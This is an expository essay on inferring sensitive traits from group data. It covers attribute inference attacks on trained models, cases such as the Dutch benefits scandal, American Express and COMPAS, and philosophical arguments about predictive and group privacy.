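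Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, argued in a 2016 blog post that statistical inference is just "science" and no threat to privacy, according to *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022). Jayaraman and Evans tested how much attribute inference attacks get from the model itself by comparing them with imputation, which fills in a missing fact from general population data without using the model. They tried four attacks newer than Fredrikson's, one of which had outperformed it in earlier work, but didn't repeat the warfarin experiment. Three of the four did worse in most tests than always guessing the most common answer. The fourth, which included imputation as one of its steps, did about as well as imputation alone.

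They then gave the attacker a more realistic task. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which operation a patient had. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic out of 10,000 from those records. Random picks would be right 28% of the time. The table shows the share of correct picks by the number of other patients' complete records the attacker already had.

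| What the attacker uses | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imputation only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and the model's answers | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and the model's internals | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| The same, with a model trained at ε = 1 | 62% | 57% | 52% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model, which supports McSherry's view. But access to the model's internals doubled the success of an attacker with only 50 records, who ranked the patients using the ten artificial neurons whose activity was most closely related to being Hispanic. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has this kind of access. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that releasing a model adds no risk if the population pattern is already public, but can be a real threat to privacy if it isn't. The comparison with smoking therefore fits published research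 better than it fits a pattern a company has learned from its customers.

Training with differential privacy didn't reduce the attacker's success at finding Hispanic patients, and the differences in the last two rows are within the experiment's margin of error. It did protect the training records in the usual sense. The ordinary model was right for 61% of the patients it had trained on but only 46% of new ones, a sign that it had partly memorised its training data. With differential privacy, both figures were 30%, so the hospital would have a much worse model.

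### Deleting a record

Jayaraman and Evans also tested deletion. In an average run, they found about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation classified as non-Hispanic but whom the attacker could identify as Hispanic from the model's internals. They then trained a new model without these patients' records, and the attacker could still identify about 23 of the 39.

The removal didn't necessarily protect the other 15 or so. About 11 previously safe patients were now exposed, which suggests that much of the change came from the randomness of training. The attacker's overall success hardly changed. The model had learned the pattern from the remaining patients and could apply it to the removed ones.

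Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records, and it takes less computation than retraining. Even if it works perfectly, the result only matches a model retrained without those records, and that model still exposed most of the removed patients. Deletion should change even less for a model trained with strong differential privacy, because the guarantee already keeps the model close to what it would have been without any one person's record.

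Deletion still protects information found only in the deleted record. A hospital can't leak a record it no longer has, and a language model retrained without a person's phone number can't reproduce it from its training data. Jayaraman and Evans see only two remedies for inference from the population pattern: limiting access to the model, and finding technical ways to limit what it reveals.

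## What harm do these inferences do?

Group inference can harm a person in four ways. A correct guess can expose something she wanted to keep private, and a wrong guess can get her treated as something she is not. A whole group can get worse treatment because its members tend to fit a pattern. And someone with a good record can be treated worse because of what other people did. Many cases involve more than one of these harms. A more accurate model reduces the harm from wrong guesses but increases the harm from exposure.

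### When the guess is right

Well-documented cases of exposure are rare, probably because people seldom learn why they saw a particular ad or suggestion. Even in the story of the Minneapolis father, the obvious example, nobody has shown that Target's model picked his daughter.

Kashmir Hill described one such case in *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (2016). One patient recognised a suggested friend as someone she had seen in the lift at the practice, and so learned that person's full name. Hill suspected that the patients all had the psychiatrist's number in their phones, but Facebook didn't confirm this. If she was right, the system applied a general pattern, that people who share a contact often know each other, and so revealed who was seeing a psychiatrist.

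A much less reliable inference can also put people in danger. *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, used 35,326 photos of 14,776 white Americans from a dating site, which showed whether each person was looking for men or women. An existing face recognition network turned each photo into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression learned to separate gay from straight users using those numbers. Given one photo each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, the model rated the gay person more likely to be gay 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photos of each person, this rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges, who saw one photo of each person, were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

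As in Kosinski's earlier study of Facebook likes, these figures measure how often the model could tell two people apart when one came from each group. Wang and Kosinski also ran a more realistic test on 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, almost seven times the base rate, but the other 53 were straight.

Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth might shape gay and straight faces differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell offered a simpler explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018). They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore make-up, glasses or beards. They also found that the two groups tended to take selfies from different angles, which changes the apparent shape of a face. John Leuner's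 *A Replication Study* (2019) used 20,910 new photos from dating sites and reported an accuracy of 68% for men and 77% for women. After Leuner blurred the faces heavily, a model still reached 63% and 72%, which shows that much of the information doesn't depend on fine facial detail. But changing a person's make-up, glasses or facial hair didn't change the models' predictions, and Leuner left open how much those predictions depended on face shape and how much on grooming and lifestyle.

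The dispute matters for biology, but settling it would do little to protect people at risk. More than 60 countries criminalise gay sex. Even if the model relies on grooming and camera angle, the police in such a country could still use it on dating photos, where it works fairly well. It would probably do worse on passport photos, where everyone poses alike. The police would then wrongly suspect more straight people, and they couldn't tell from the scores alone that this was happening.

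### When the guess is wrong

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a well-known case of an authority acting on wrong guesses. From 2013, the Dutch tax office scored applications for childcare benefit using a model trained on past applications to predict which ones were likely to contain errors or fraud. According to *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report by Amnesty International, one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the model's output did not include reasons for the scores.

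This is risk profiling, which Amnesty International (2025) criticises for selecting people by statistical likelihood, without any concrete sign that they are breaking a rule. A check need not do much harm if it ends when the official finds nothing wrong. But the tax office could stop a family's payments during a check, and it read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

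The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that for more than six years the tax office had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters, so some could not get a payment plan or debt restructuring.

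It is unclear how many of the affected families the model selected. Others came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman criticised the tax office's harsh treatment of 232 families who used one such agency. A better model would have flagged fewer innocent parents, but it would not have helped these families. The repayment rule would also still have ruined people who had made a small mistake.

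Having a person check the model's choices was not enough either. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the tax office failed ten of twelve checks by the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax office couldn't show that people were meaningfully involved in decisions made with algorithms, and it did too little to prevent discrimination by automated selection criteria. It expects to need several more years to fix everything. In 2025 the authority found that the tax office often couldn't show whether it had examined the risk of discrimination before introducing its older selection tools, because the documents were missing.

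### When a whole group fares worse

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, shows how a group can suffer even if nobody records who belongs to it. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and some claimed it while still living at home. The legal scholar Çapkurt explains that DUO used risk profiling to decide which students to investigate. The profile gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, in vocational education, or registered at an address close to their parents' home.

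DUO's algorithm didn't include ethnicity, but students with a migration background fitted its criteria more often, so DUO investigated them more often. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that in November 2024 the data protection authority found the algorithm discriminatory. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students. Computable reports that Wolfsen complained that the problems at DUO and the tax office had come to light late, and said that more open agencies and more alert judges could have prevented much suffering.

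Uneven checks can also produce misleading evidence that they were justified. Suppose 5% of students cheat in each of two groups of 1,000, and an agency visits 300 students in the first group and 60 in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students visited | 300 | 60 |
| Cheats found | 15 | 3 |
| Honest students visited | 285 | 57 |

The agency finds five times as many cheats in the first group. Anyone who looks only at the number of cases will conclude that the agency was right to focus on that group, and a model trained on those cases may learn to target it too. The agency could avoid this mistake by comparing the share of visits that uncover cheating, which is 5% in both groups, or by visiting some students at random. Meanwhile, honest students in the first group are five times as likely to be visited as those in the other group.

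Unequal treatment can include different prices, as well as the different job offers people see because of skewed ad delivery. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings on "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to set an individual's price. Its staff studied documents from companies that sell pricing tools and found that the tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, a shop profiles someone as a new parent and shows her more expensive baby thermometers first.

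The evidence that companies can do this is stronger than the evidence that they commonly do. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative published a test in which 437 volunteers checked prices on the grocery delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price at the same time, and some prices differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said the differences came from random tests that didn't use personal data, and it soon ended the tests. If Instacart's account is correct, shoppers were shown different prices, but not because of anything inferred about them.

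Random tests can, however, provide the data for individual prices. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, describes an experiment in which the recruitment site ZipRecruiter showed random prices to new business customers. A model then learned how customers with different characteristics responded. Individual prices based on the model raised expected profits by 19% compared with the best single price. The customers as a whole were worse off, but more than 60% of them got a lower price than they otherwise would have. Individual pricing therefore doesn't harm everyone in a group, and banning it would raise some people's prices. But the people who pay more may not be able to afford it, because a model may assign a high price to a customer who has nowhere else to shop as well as to one who is rich.

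### When other people's behaviour counts against you

In October 2008 Kevin Johnson, a businessman from Atlanta, learned from a letter that American Express had cut his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. One of the company's reasons was that other customers who had used their cards where he had recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express". Johnson told ABC News that he had never paid late. ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers* (2009) reports that his credit score was 764 out of 850, which most experts would call excellent.

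American Express refused to tell him which shops had counted against him. He suspected a Walmart in his part of Atlanta, where he had used the card for the first time the month before. The New York Times' *American Express Kept a (Very) Watchful Eye on Charges* (2009) describes other information the company used, including local house prices, the customer's mortgage lender and, for small businesses, the health of their industry. The company also looked for similarities between a customer's spending and that of people who had trouble paying.

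Two days after the ABC broadcast, American Express said it would stop using shopping patterns. Cuomo and Shaylor (2009), in *'GMA' Gets Answers*, report that the company admitted these patterns had been a "contributing factor" in some cuts. It denied ever having a blacklist of shops, and a spokeswoman said the letters had wrongly suggested that it looked at specific merchants. The company said its main consideration was always how much debt a customer had. The public therefore never learned how much other shoppers' behaviour had contributed to Johnson's cut. Johnson became a consumer advocate and eventually ran for public office, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

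A lower limit can also make the prediction look more accurate than it was. Credit scores depend partly on how much of the available credit a person uses. If someone owes $1,900, cutting her limit from $10,800 to $3,800 raises that share from about 18% to 50%. Her score may then fall even though she hasn't borrowed more, and the next lender will see the lower score without knowing that her limit was cut because other people paid late.

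Robert Manning, an expert on the card industry, accused American Express of an "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member. He also pointed out that someone who switches to a discount shop may be careful with money. The charge of fallacy is a little too strong, because a company can treat shopping at the same places as weak evidence without assuming that every shopper is alike. But American Express already had years of Johnson's own payments, which were much stronger evidence, so the habits of other Walmart shoppers should hardly have changed its estimate.

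Dutch debt collectors now use some similar information. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned about their use of AI after examining a sample of agencies. According to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026), agencies use AI to estimate the chance of collecting a debt and to search registers and the internet for debtors' bank details, businesses and social media activity. Drimble's *Incassobureaus zetten AI in om te bepalen of jij kunt betalen* (2026) adds that place of residence, credit score and payment history determine whom staff can approach first.

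Payment history reflects the debtor's own conduct, but her address is informative mainly because of how her neighbours behave. A poor tenant in a prosperous town could be put at the top of the list for demands she can't meet. The Priva-See app made the same kind of mistake when it inferred people's incomes from their addresses. The authority warns of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment, and says that an employee who can answer for the result must be involved in every important decision. The Dutch government had already acknowledged some risks in 2024. The authority's warning concerns possible harms and doesn't establish how often they have occurred.

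### The Loomis case

Judging a person by other people's conduct is most serious when prison is at stake. Police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 after a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, for offending before trial, offending in general and violent offending. The judge cited the report and sentenced him to six years in prison.

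Loomis appealed. He argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS only provided information about groups, and that he couldn't check its accuracy because the company kept its method secret. He also objected that it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) because the judge had also relied on independent factors, as the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* explains.

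In its judgment, which FindLaw reproduces, the court accepted that COMPAS "does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual offender will reoffend" but compares the offender with a similar group. It therefore required reports with COMPAS scores to carry a warning that, among other things, the scores rest on group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long.

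The warning is correct but doesn't help a judge decide how to weigh the score. A judge would benefit more from knowing what share of people with the same score reoffended, and how much the score adds to the criminal record already in the file. Route Fifty's *We use big data to sentence criminals* (2017) goes further than the court, arguing that tools like COMPAS cannot make predictions about individual defendants at all. That seems overstated. A 60% risk score would be a prediction about Loomis in the same sense that a 60% chance of rain is a prediction about tomorrow. It would also apply to everyone else with the same answers, and four in ten of them would not reoffend.

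### A right to be treated as an individual

Many people feel that something is wrong with such judgments even if the percentages are accurate. The US Supreme Court gave this idea legal force in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made its female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average and draw their pensions for longer. The court accepted that the average was true but ruled that the charge was illegal sex discrimination, because the law protected each woman as an individual. Many women die earlier than the average man, and they had taken home less pay without getting a longer retirement.

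This rule is demanding because the department couldn't have found out in advance which women would die young. The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more permissive in *Loomis*, where it accepted the use of sex in COMPAS because it made the scores more accurate. The decisions don't contradict each other, since *Manhart* concerned employment law, but the courts differed on whether accuracy is a good enough reason to use sex.

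In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), the philosopher and legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson offers a less demanding rule that still allows statistical evidence. He argues that treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her life through her choices, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available, and not judging her in a way that belittles her ability to choose. American Express failed this test if it gave other shoppers' habits more weight than Johnson's record of paying on time. The pension charge in *Manhart* might pass most of it, since the department could have learned little from a woman's choices about how long she would live. Eidelson's account therefore explains what is wrong with ignoring good evidence about a person, but it is less helpful to someone about whom only group evidence exists.

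Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, doubts that there is a general right of this kind. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argues that all judgment relies on generalisations, including judgment that seems individual. For example, a rule might require airline pilots to retire at 60. Giving each pilot a medical examination instead would be less crude, but it would still rely on generalisation, because the doctor can interpret the results only by knowing what happened to other people with similar results. Schauer still thinks that decision-makers should sometimes ignore accurate generalisations, particularly about race and sex, because using them can reinforce a group's disadvantage. On this view, the women in *Manhart* had good grounds to object to the use of sex, but not to the use of averages.

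Schauer seems right that every judgment about a person relies on generalisation. That makes it hard to condemn all group inference, but we can still criticise the use of a weak generalisation when a better one is available. The medical examination is better than the age limit because it separates fit pilots from unfit ones, including among those over 60. Asgarinia (2023), in *Big Data as Tracking Technology and Problems of the Group*, raises a fairness concern that applies whether or not better evidence exists. A person may lose out because of a trait she didn't choose, such as poor health, and if the judgment comes from a statistical profile, she may not even have the trait.

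### What the inferences are good for

Medicine relies heavily on group inference. Doctors in England offer statins to people whose estimated risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years is at least 10%, and the estimate comes from the records of millions of other patients. Of the people exactly at that threshold, nine in ten would not have a heart attack or stroke in that decade even without statins. Few people consider this unjust, because the patient hears the estimate, stands to benefit from it and can decline the treatment.

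Group data can also help people no doctor has examined. Asgarinia describes how researchers used anonymous phone records to follow the movements of Haitians during the 2010 cholera epidemic. Many people carried the disease from the affected coastal areas to cities, so the records helped predict where it would appear next. Similar data have helped track malaria and Covid-19. But Asgarinia warns that authorities can use the same findings to restrict the movement of everyone in a group, and that health profiles may later reach insurers, lenders and employers.

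Fraud detection is useful for a similar reason. Card companies flag payments that don't fit a customer's habits, such as a large casino withdrawal by someone who never gambles. Since fraud is rare, many of the flagged payments will be genuine. But if the bank texts the customer about each one, she can correct a mistake herself in a few seconds. Çapkurt notes that risk profiling also lets public authorities make better use of limited staff. The Dutch tax office could have treated a high score in much the same way as the bank treats a flagged payment, by asking the parent for the missing document before it stopped the money.

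## Does an inference violate privacy, and can a group hold a right against it?

Most of the harm in the Dutch benefits scandal came from what officials did with a guess, such as stopping a family's payments. A person might also object to the guess itself, even if nobody acts on it. Many statisticians think the guess doesn't violate her privacy, because they regard inference from other people's data as science. Philosophers are more divided, and much of their dispute is about what people give up when they let others see something.

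### What people leave in the open

In *The Right to Privacy* (1975), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines someone who owns a picture and has a right that others not look at it. He gives up that right if he invites people to look. Thomson thinks he also gives it up if he absent-mindedly leaves the picture where visitors would have to go to some trouble to avoid seeing it. Similarly, if a couple shout at each other with the windows open, a passer-by who stops to listen behaves badly but violates no right of theirs.

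Thomson was writing about looking and listening, but Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that her reasoning seems to cover inference too. Someone who has given up his right over a school photograph has presumably also given up his right over anything others can infer from it, such as which school he attended. On this view, the stranger in the health study has no complaint, because she let the observer see her purchase.

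Rumbold and Wilson reject this view because they think people can waive a right only on purpose. A driver who leaves his keys in the car has not given the car away. But people can accidentally make it impossible for others to fulfil a duty. A neighbour who can't help hearing an argument does nothing wrong by hearing it, but she can still avoid listening closely and keep what she hears to herself.

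Rumbold and Wilson apply this to inference with an invented actress, Annabel, who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. To promote medical research, she posts her genetic code online under her own name, without realising that a specialist could find the disorder in it. Brian, a researcher, finds the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he violates her right to privacy, because she meant to publish the code but not the diagnosis. They think he could have published her eye colour without violating that right, since he had no reason to think she wanted to hide it.

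Rumbold and Wilson's real example is Samaritans Radar, an app that a British suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people who wrote the tweets. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Following protests, it permanently withdrew the app nine days after the launch. Rumbold and Wilson think the app did violate privacy, because most people regard suicidal thoughts as private. They see no such problem with using tweets to estimate who has flu.

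They accept an awkward consequence of their view. If Annabel met Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduced her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right just by making the effort. But they allow that an infringement can be justified, as when a family works out that a sister has lost her job and helps her. They also excuse inferences people can't help drawing, and limit the duty to facts the observer has reason to think the person wants to keep private.

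This last limit causes trouble for minorities. An Orthodox Jewish woman may regard a photograph of her uncovered hair as private, while a neighbour who doesn't know the custom sees an ordinary picture. Rumbold and Wilson reply that the neighbour should consider whether she belongs to a minority with its own norms. But to do that he has to guess her religion, which she may also want to keep private.

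### Tim's neighbour and Munch's X-ray

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite position. Under his "Inference Principle", someone who has obtained information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Jones willingly tells his neighbour Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of such trucks are very likely to vote Republican. He concludes that Jones probably does too, although Jones wanted to hide this from him. Mainz finds it hard to see where Tim could have wronged Jones, because Jones volunteered the details about his truck and everyone else's data were public.

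Mainz also disputes the claim that people can waive rights only on purpose. If consent is a form of communication, as some philosophers think, people can communicate it without intending to. His stronger objection concerns what Rumbold and Wilson's view would require of Tim. If Tim already knows how trucks relate to votes, and knows that he couldn't help drawing the conclusion, he would have some duty to look away before he sees the truck and to put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about it. Rumbold and Wilson could say that this duty is weak and that ordinary politeness outweighs it, but then the right would give Jones little protection.

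The Inference Principle has its own weakness. Mainz argues that a series of legitimate steps can't end in a violation, but one of those steps is drawing the inference, and the two sides disagree about whether that step is legitimate. He supports his view that it is with Thomson's claim that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". He also writes that people who waive their right over some information waive it over anything others infer from it. This is plausible for another of his examples, a man who tells a doctor that he is on dialysis, since that practically implies kidney failure. It is less plausible for Jones, whose vote doesn't follow from his truck. To infer it, Tim also needed information about many other people, which Jones had no say over.

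Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu go further and deny that there is any moral right to privacy. In *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy*, they argue that acquiring information is something that happens to a person rather than an action, so we can have rights only against certain ways of getting information and certain uses of it. This seems right about a thought that occurs to a dinner guest. But training a model on a million profiles and running it on a list of names are actions that somebody decides to take, so a right could cover them even on Persson and Savulescu's view.

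Lauritz Munch offers the strongest challenge to Mainz. Suppose one man points an X-ray device at a stranger's locked briefcase and gets a picture of the contents that is right 85% of the time. Another man feeds what he can see of the stranger into a model, which predicts the contents equally well. Munch argues that the two acts need not differ morally when the evidence is about equally strong, so if the X-ray violates the stranger's right to privacy, the prediction can too.

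Mainz doesn't attempt a full reply, but suggests that the X-ray seems worse because the model used only legitimately obtained information. This explanation works only if he can say what is illegitimate about the X-ray. If the problem is that it reveals what the owner tried to hide, the model does the same. His argument would be stronger if the problem were interference with the owner's property, because the model never touches the briefcase. Thomson held a similar view, that privacy rights are really rights over our bodies and belongings. Anyone who thinks privacy matters for its own sake should find Munch's comparison hard to dismiss.

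His requirement that the evidence be strong excludes many real inferences. Inferring a 30% chance that a buyer has the condition is very different from X-raying her medical file. The calendar entry that mentioned two months on Concerta is much closer to the X-ray.

### Testing the views on three guesses

Suppose a woman's public posts mention nausea and giving up wine, and an acquaintance uses a language model to find out whether she is pregnant. Thomson's view and the Inference Principle allow this. Rumbold and Wilson's view forbids it if he has reason to think that she is keeping the news to herself, as people in early pregnancy often do. Mainz notes that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online, and should perhaps be more careful. But people can know this without knowing what a particular post reveals. The Reddit user who mentioned a hook turn presumably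 didn't realise that it pointed to Melbourne. Rumbold and Wilson seem right about deliberate attempts to find out what someone is hiding, even if their view is too strict about idle thoughts.

Now suppose the woman has posted nothing, and the observer guesses that she is a Latter-day Saint only because most people in her town are. Mainz discusses a similar case, in which Facebook infers a non-user's politics from what her friends have said about their own. He denies that this violates her right to privacy, since we all make such guesses about each other. Facebook may still have done something wrong if it took her details from her friends' address books without her consent, or if it uses the guess to manipulate her vote.

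Rumbold and Wilson wrote about information that people have made public, so their view is harder to apply here. The woman never waived any right over her religion, which suggests that they would protect her. On Munch's view, the guess is probably too weak to violate her privacy. Mainz is more convincing here, because the guess rests on a fact about the town and not on anything particular to her. An employer who rejects her because of the guess wrongs her, but he does not do so by discovering a secret.

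False guesses are a hard case for a theory of privacy. If the acquaintance concludes that the woman is pregnant and she isn't, he has discovered nothing. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone violates her right to privacy. Munch's *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy* describes a theory that supports this reaction, on which someone who reads your diary diminishes your privacy because he learns facts about you. A false guess would therefore not diminish it. But Munch distinguishes losing privacy from having one's right to privacy violated, and thinks that mass surveillance by the NSA, an American intelligence agency, may have violated people's right to privacy without diminishing their privacy. American law also recognises a privacy claim against someone who publicly portrays a person in a false light.

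A practical reason to count false guesses as privacy violations too is that whoever runs a model can't tell them from correct ones. The model that looked for a trait shared by 2% of people flagged 180 people correctly and 980 wrongly. If only a correct guess can violate privacy, only the 180 have a complaint. But the person running the model can't follow a rule that protects only them, because he doesn't know who they are. He has to flag all 1,160 or none.

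### Is predictive privacy about privacy or discrimination?

Mühlhoff designed his concept of predictive privacy to cover all 1,160. Someone violates the predictive privacy of a person or group by predicting sensitive information about them "without their knowledge or against their will", in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, and Mühlhoff adds that accuracy doesn't make it more legitimate to treat people differently because of a prediction.

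Mühlhoff makes unequal treatment part of his definition of privacy, which is unusual. Someone who secretly reads a woman's diary violates her privacy even if he will never treat her differently afterwards. Mühlhoff includes unequal treatment because he thinks the issue is equality and fairness. He worries less about a prediction about one person than about the power of large organisations to sort everyone at once.

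Predictive privacy therefore sounds like a rule against discrimination, but it differs in three ways. Discrimination law usually applies when someone has treated people worse because of a protected trait, such as sex or race. The violation Mühlhoff describes happens earlier, when someone makes the prediction, so nobody has to prove that worse treatment followed. It can also involve traits that discrimination law often leaves out, such as low income. And a prediction doesn't violate predictive privacy if the people it concerns know about it and agree to it, whereas an employer normally can't excuse discrimination by getting applicants' consent.

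The wrong Mühlhoff describes therefore combines a privacy violation with discrimination, and either can occur without the other. When Facebook apparently revealed a psychiatrist's patients to each other, the patients had a privacy complaint even if nobody treated them differently. The Dutch student finance agency discriminated against students with a migration background without estimating anyone's ethnicity. An employer who secretly predicts which applicants are pregnant and rejects them commits both wrongs, and Mühlhoff's definition fits this kind of case best.

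In *Analogous Wrongs*, Schneider concludes that privacy rights can help prevent discrimination under certain conditions, but that relying on them may add to the burdens of people who already risk discrimination. A gay employee, for example, might have to hide his private life from a hostile manager, and so bear the burden of the manager's prejudice himself. Predictive privacy avoids some of this problem because it restricts the organisation that makes the prediction, rather than requiring the employee to hide anything.

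### From shared secrets to groups made by algorithms

Mühlhoff's definition mentions groups as well as individuals. The idea that a group can have privacy is much older than machine learning, but it originally meant something different. In *Individual and Group Privacy* (1978), the American legal scholar Edward Bloustein wrote about people who share confidences and rely on each other to keep them, such as lovers, or lawyers and their clients. One of his examples is the huddle in American football, where a team agrees on its next play. Television viewers can hear the plan, as long as the other team doesn't hear it in time to react. Bloustein still regarded this privacy as a right of the individuals in the group.

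In 1999 the Dutch philosopher Anton Vedder described how data mining can harm people who have shared no confidences and may never have met. It turns personal data into statements about groups, such as the residents of a postcode. These statements name nobody, but they can hurt the group's members much as a statement about a named person would. Vedder called the interest at stake categorial privacy. He also distinguished facts that are true of every member of a group from facts that are true only of the group as a whole. The 30% rate among buyers is true only of the group, so an insurer who charges every buyer more judges most of them by an illness they don't have.

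The philosopher Luciano Floridi drew the more radical conclusion that groups can have privacy rights of their own, which are more than the sum of their members' rights. He compared most people to sardines, each of which may think the fisherman's net is meant for it, when the fisherman wants the whole shoal, so that protecting the sardine requires protecting the shoal. His clearest example of such a right is a private funeral, where it would be odd to say that each mourner has a separate right to the privacy of the occasion.

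*Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) brought together lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to ask whether a group can have privacy of its own ("its" privacy), beyond the privacy of its members ("their" privacy). The contributors disagreed about what counts as a group. Some wrote about political or ethnic groups, others about groups created by algorithms. The data researcher Linnet Taylor stressed that people in an algorithmic group don't choose to join it and may not know it exists.

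Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of data, argued in 2017 that even these groups should have a right to privacy. One of his examples is dog owners in Wales aged 38 to 40 who exercise regularly. If an insurer offers them a discount, being in the group affects their lives even if they don't know the group exists. What one member does, such as defaulting on a loan, can also change how companies see the others. He concluded that the members share an interest in how others describe the group, and that the group itself should have a right against unwanted changes to its identity.

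### Two concepts of group privacy

In 2020 the philosophers Michele Loi and Markus Christen argued that this debate had mixed up two things. One is the privacy of shared secrets, which they named after the saying "what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas". A group has it when all the members know certain personal facts about one or more of them and outsiders don't. The secret is sometimes kept from all outsiders, but more often only from particular people. Friends on a stag night don't mind that the police in Las Vegas know what they did, as long as their wives don't find out.

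Loi and Christen agree with Floridi that this kind of privacy belongs to the group. Suppose four friends each tell the others a secret that nobody else knows. None of them now has individual privacy over her own secret, because the other three know it, but the group has privacy against everyone else. Loi and Christen also think a group can have a right to this privacy. If a Juventus footballer can't train because of a personal problem, the club has a reason to hide this from its next opponent, apart from the player's wish for privacy.

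The other concept is inferential privacy, the degree to which others can't infer sensitive facts about someone from the available data. Group inference threatens this kind of privacy. Loi and Christen's definition counts only valid inferences, so it doesn't cover the 980 people the model wrongly flagged.

They also distinguish two kinds of group. The members of some groups, such as families, clubs and political parties, know they form a group and can usually act together. Other groups are just people who share a feature, such as smokers, or people who drive red cars, eat rice and have long hair. Many groups fall in between, and a group can change from one kind to the other. In Facebook's early days, users could click on a band's name to see who else had listed it as an interest, which let people who had only shared a taste find each other and become a community.

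### The smokers' veto

Loi and Christen's main argument against an absolute right to inferential privacy uses the example of a smoker who pays more for insurance. Such a right would have let each smoker forbid scientists to discover that smoking causes cancer. A collective veto would be no better, because smokers who couldn't quit might have voted against the research to keep their premiums down, which would have harmed everyone who might later have started smoking. An absolute right would also forbid conclusions that people can't avoid drawing.

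The argument is convincing against a veto on research, but it doesn't show that insurers should be free to use the results as they like. It also applies less well to patterns that a company keeps to itself, as Target did, because a veto on those wouldn't deprive the public of medical knowledge. Loi and Christen are willing to accept a limited right to as much inferential privacy as people can have without imposing unreasonable burdens on others. They admit that its limits would often be unclear.

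If people have such a right, Loi and Christen think it belongs to individuals and not to groups whose members merely share a feature. They draw this conclusion from both main theories of what rights are for. According to the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interest. A football club such as Juventus has interests that survive when all its players have left, but the drivers of red cars who eat rice and have long hair have only their separate interests, which may happen to be similar. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over what others must do, including the power to release them from a duty. People who don't know that they form a group can't exercise this control together. They could if they found each other and organised, but they would then be a different kind of group.

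Loi and Christen test this on a society in which gay people hide their homosexuality out of guilt and fear of punishment. An algorithm that identifies gay people there threatens all of them in the same way. Each has a strong interest in stopping it, but in Loi and Christen's view these remain individual interests, because they have never thought of themselves as a group.

### Who could speak for such a group?

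The argument from the will theory is the weaker of the two. Babies can't exercise control over other people's duties either, yet most of us think they have rights, which their parents exercise for them. Mittelstadt makes a similar point about algorithmic groups. He thinks a group can hold a right if it is a proper object of moral concern, even if it can't act. His model is the American class action. The owners of a car with a faulty safety harness don't form a meaningful group until somebody sues on their behalf.

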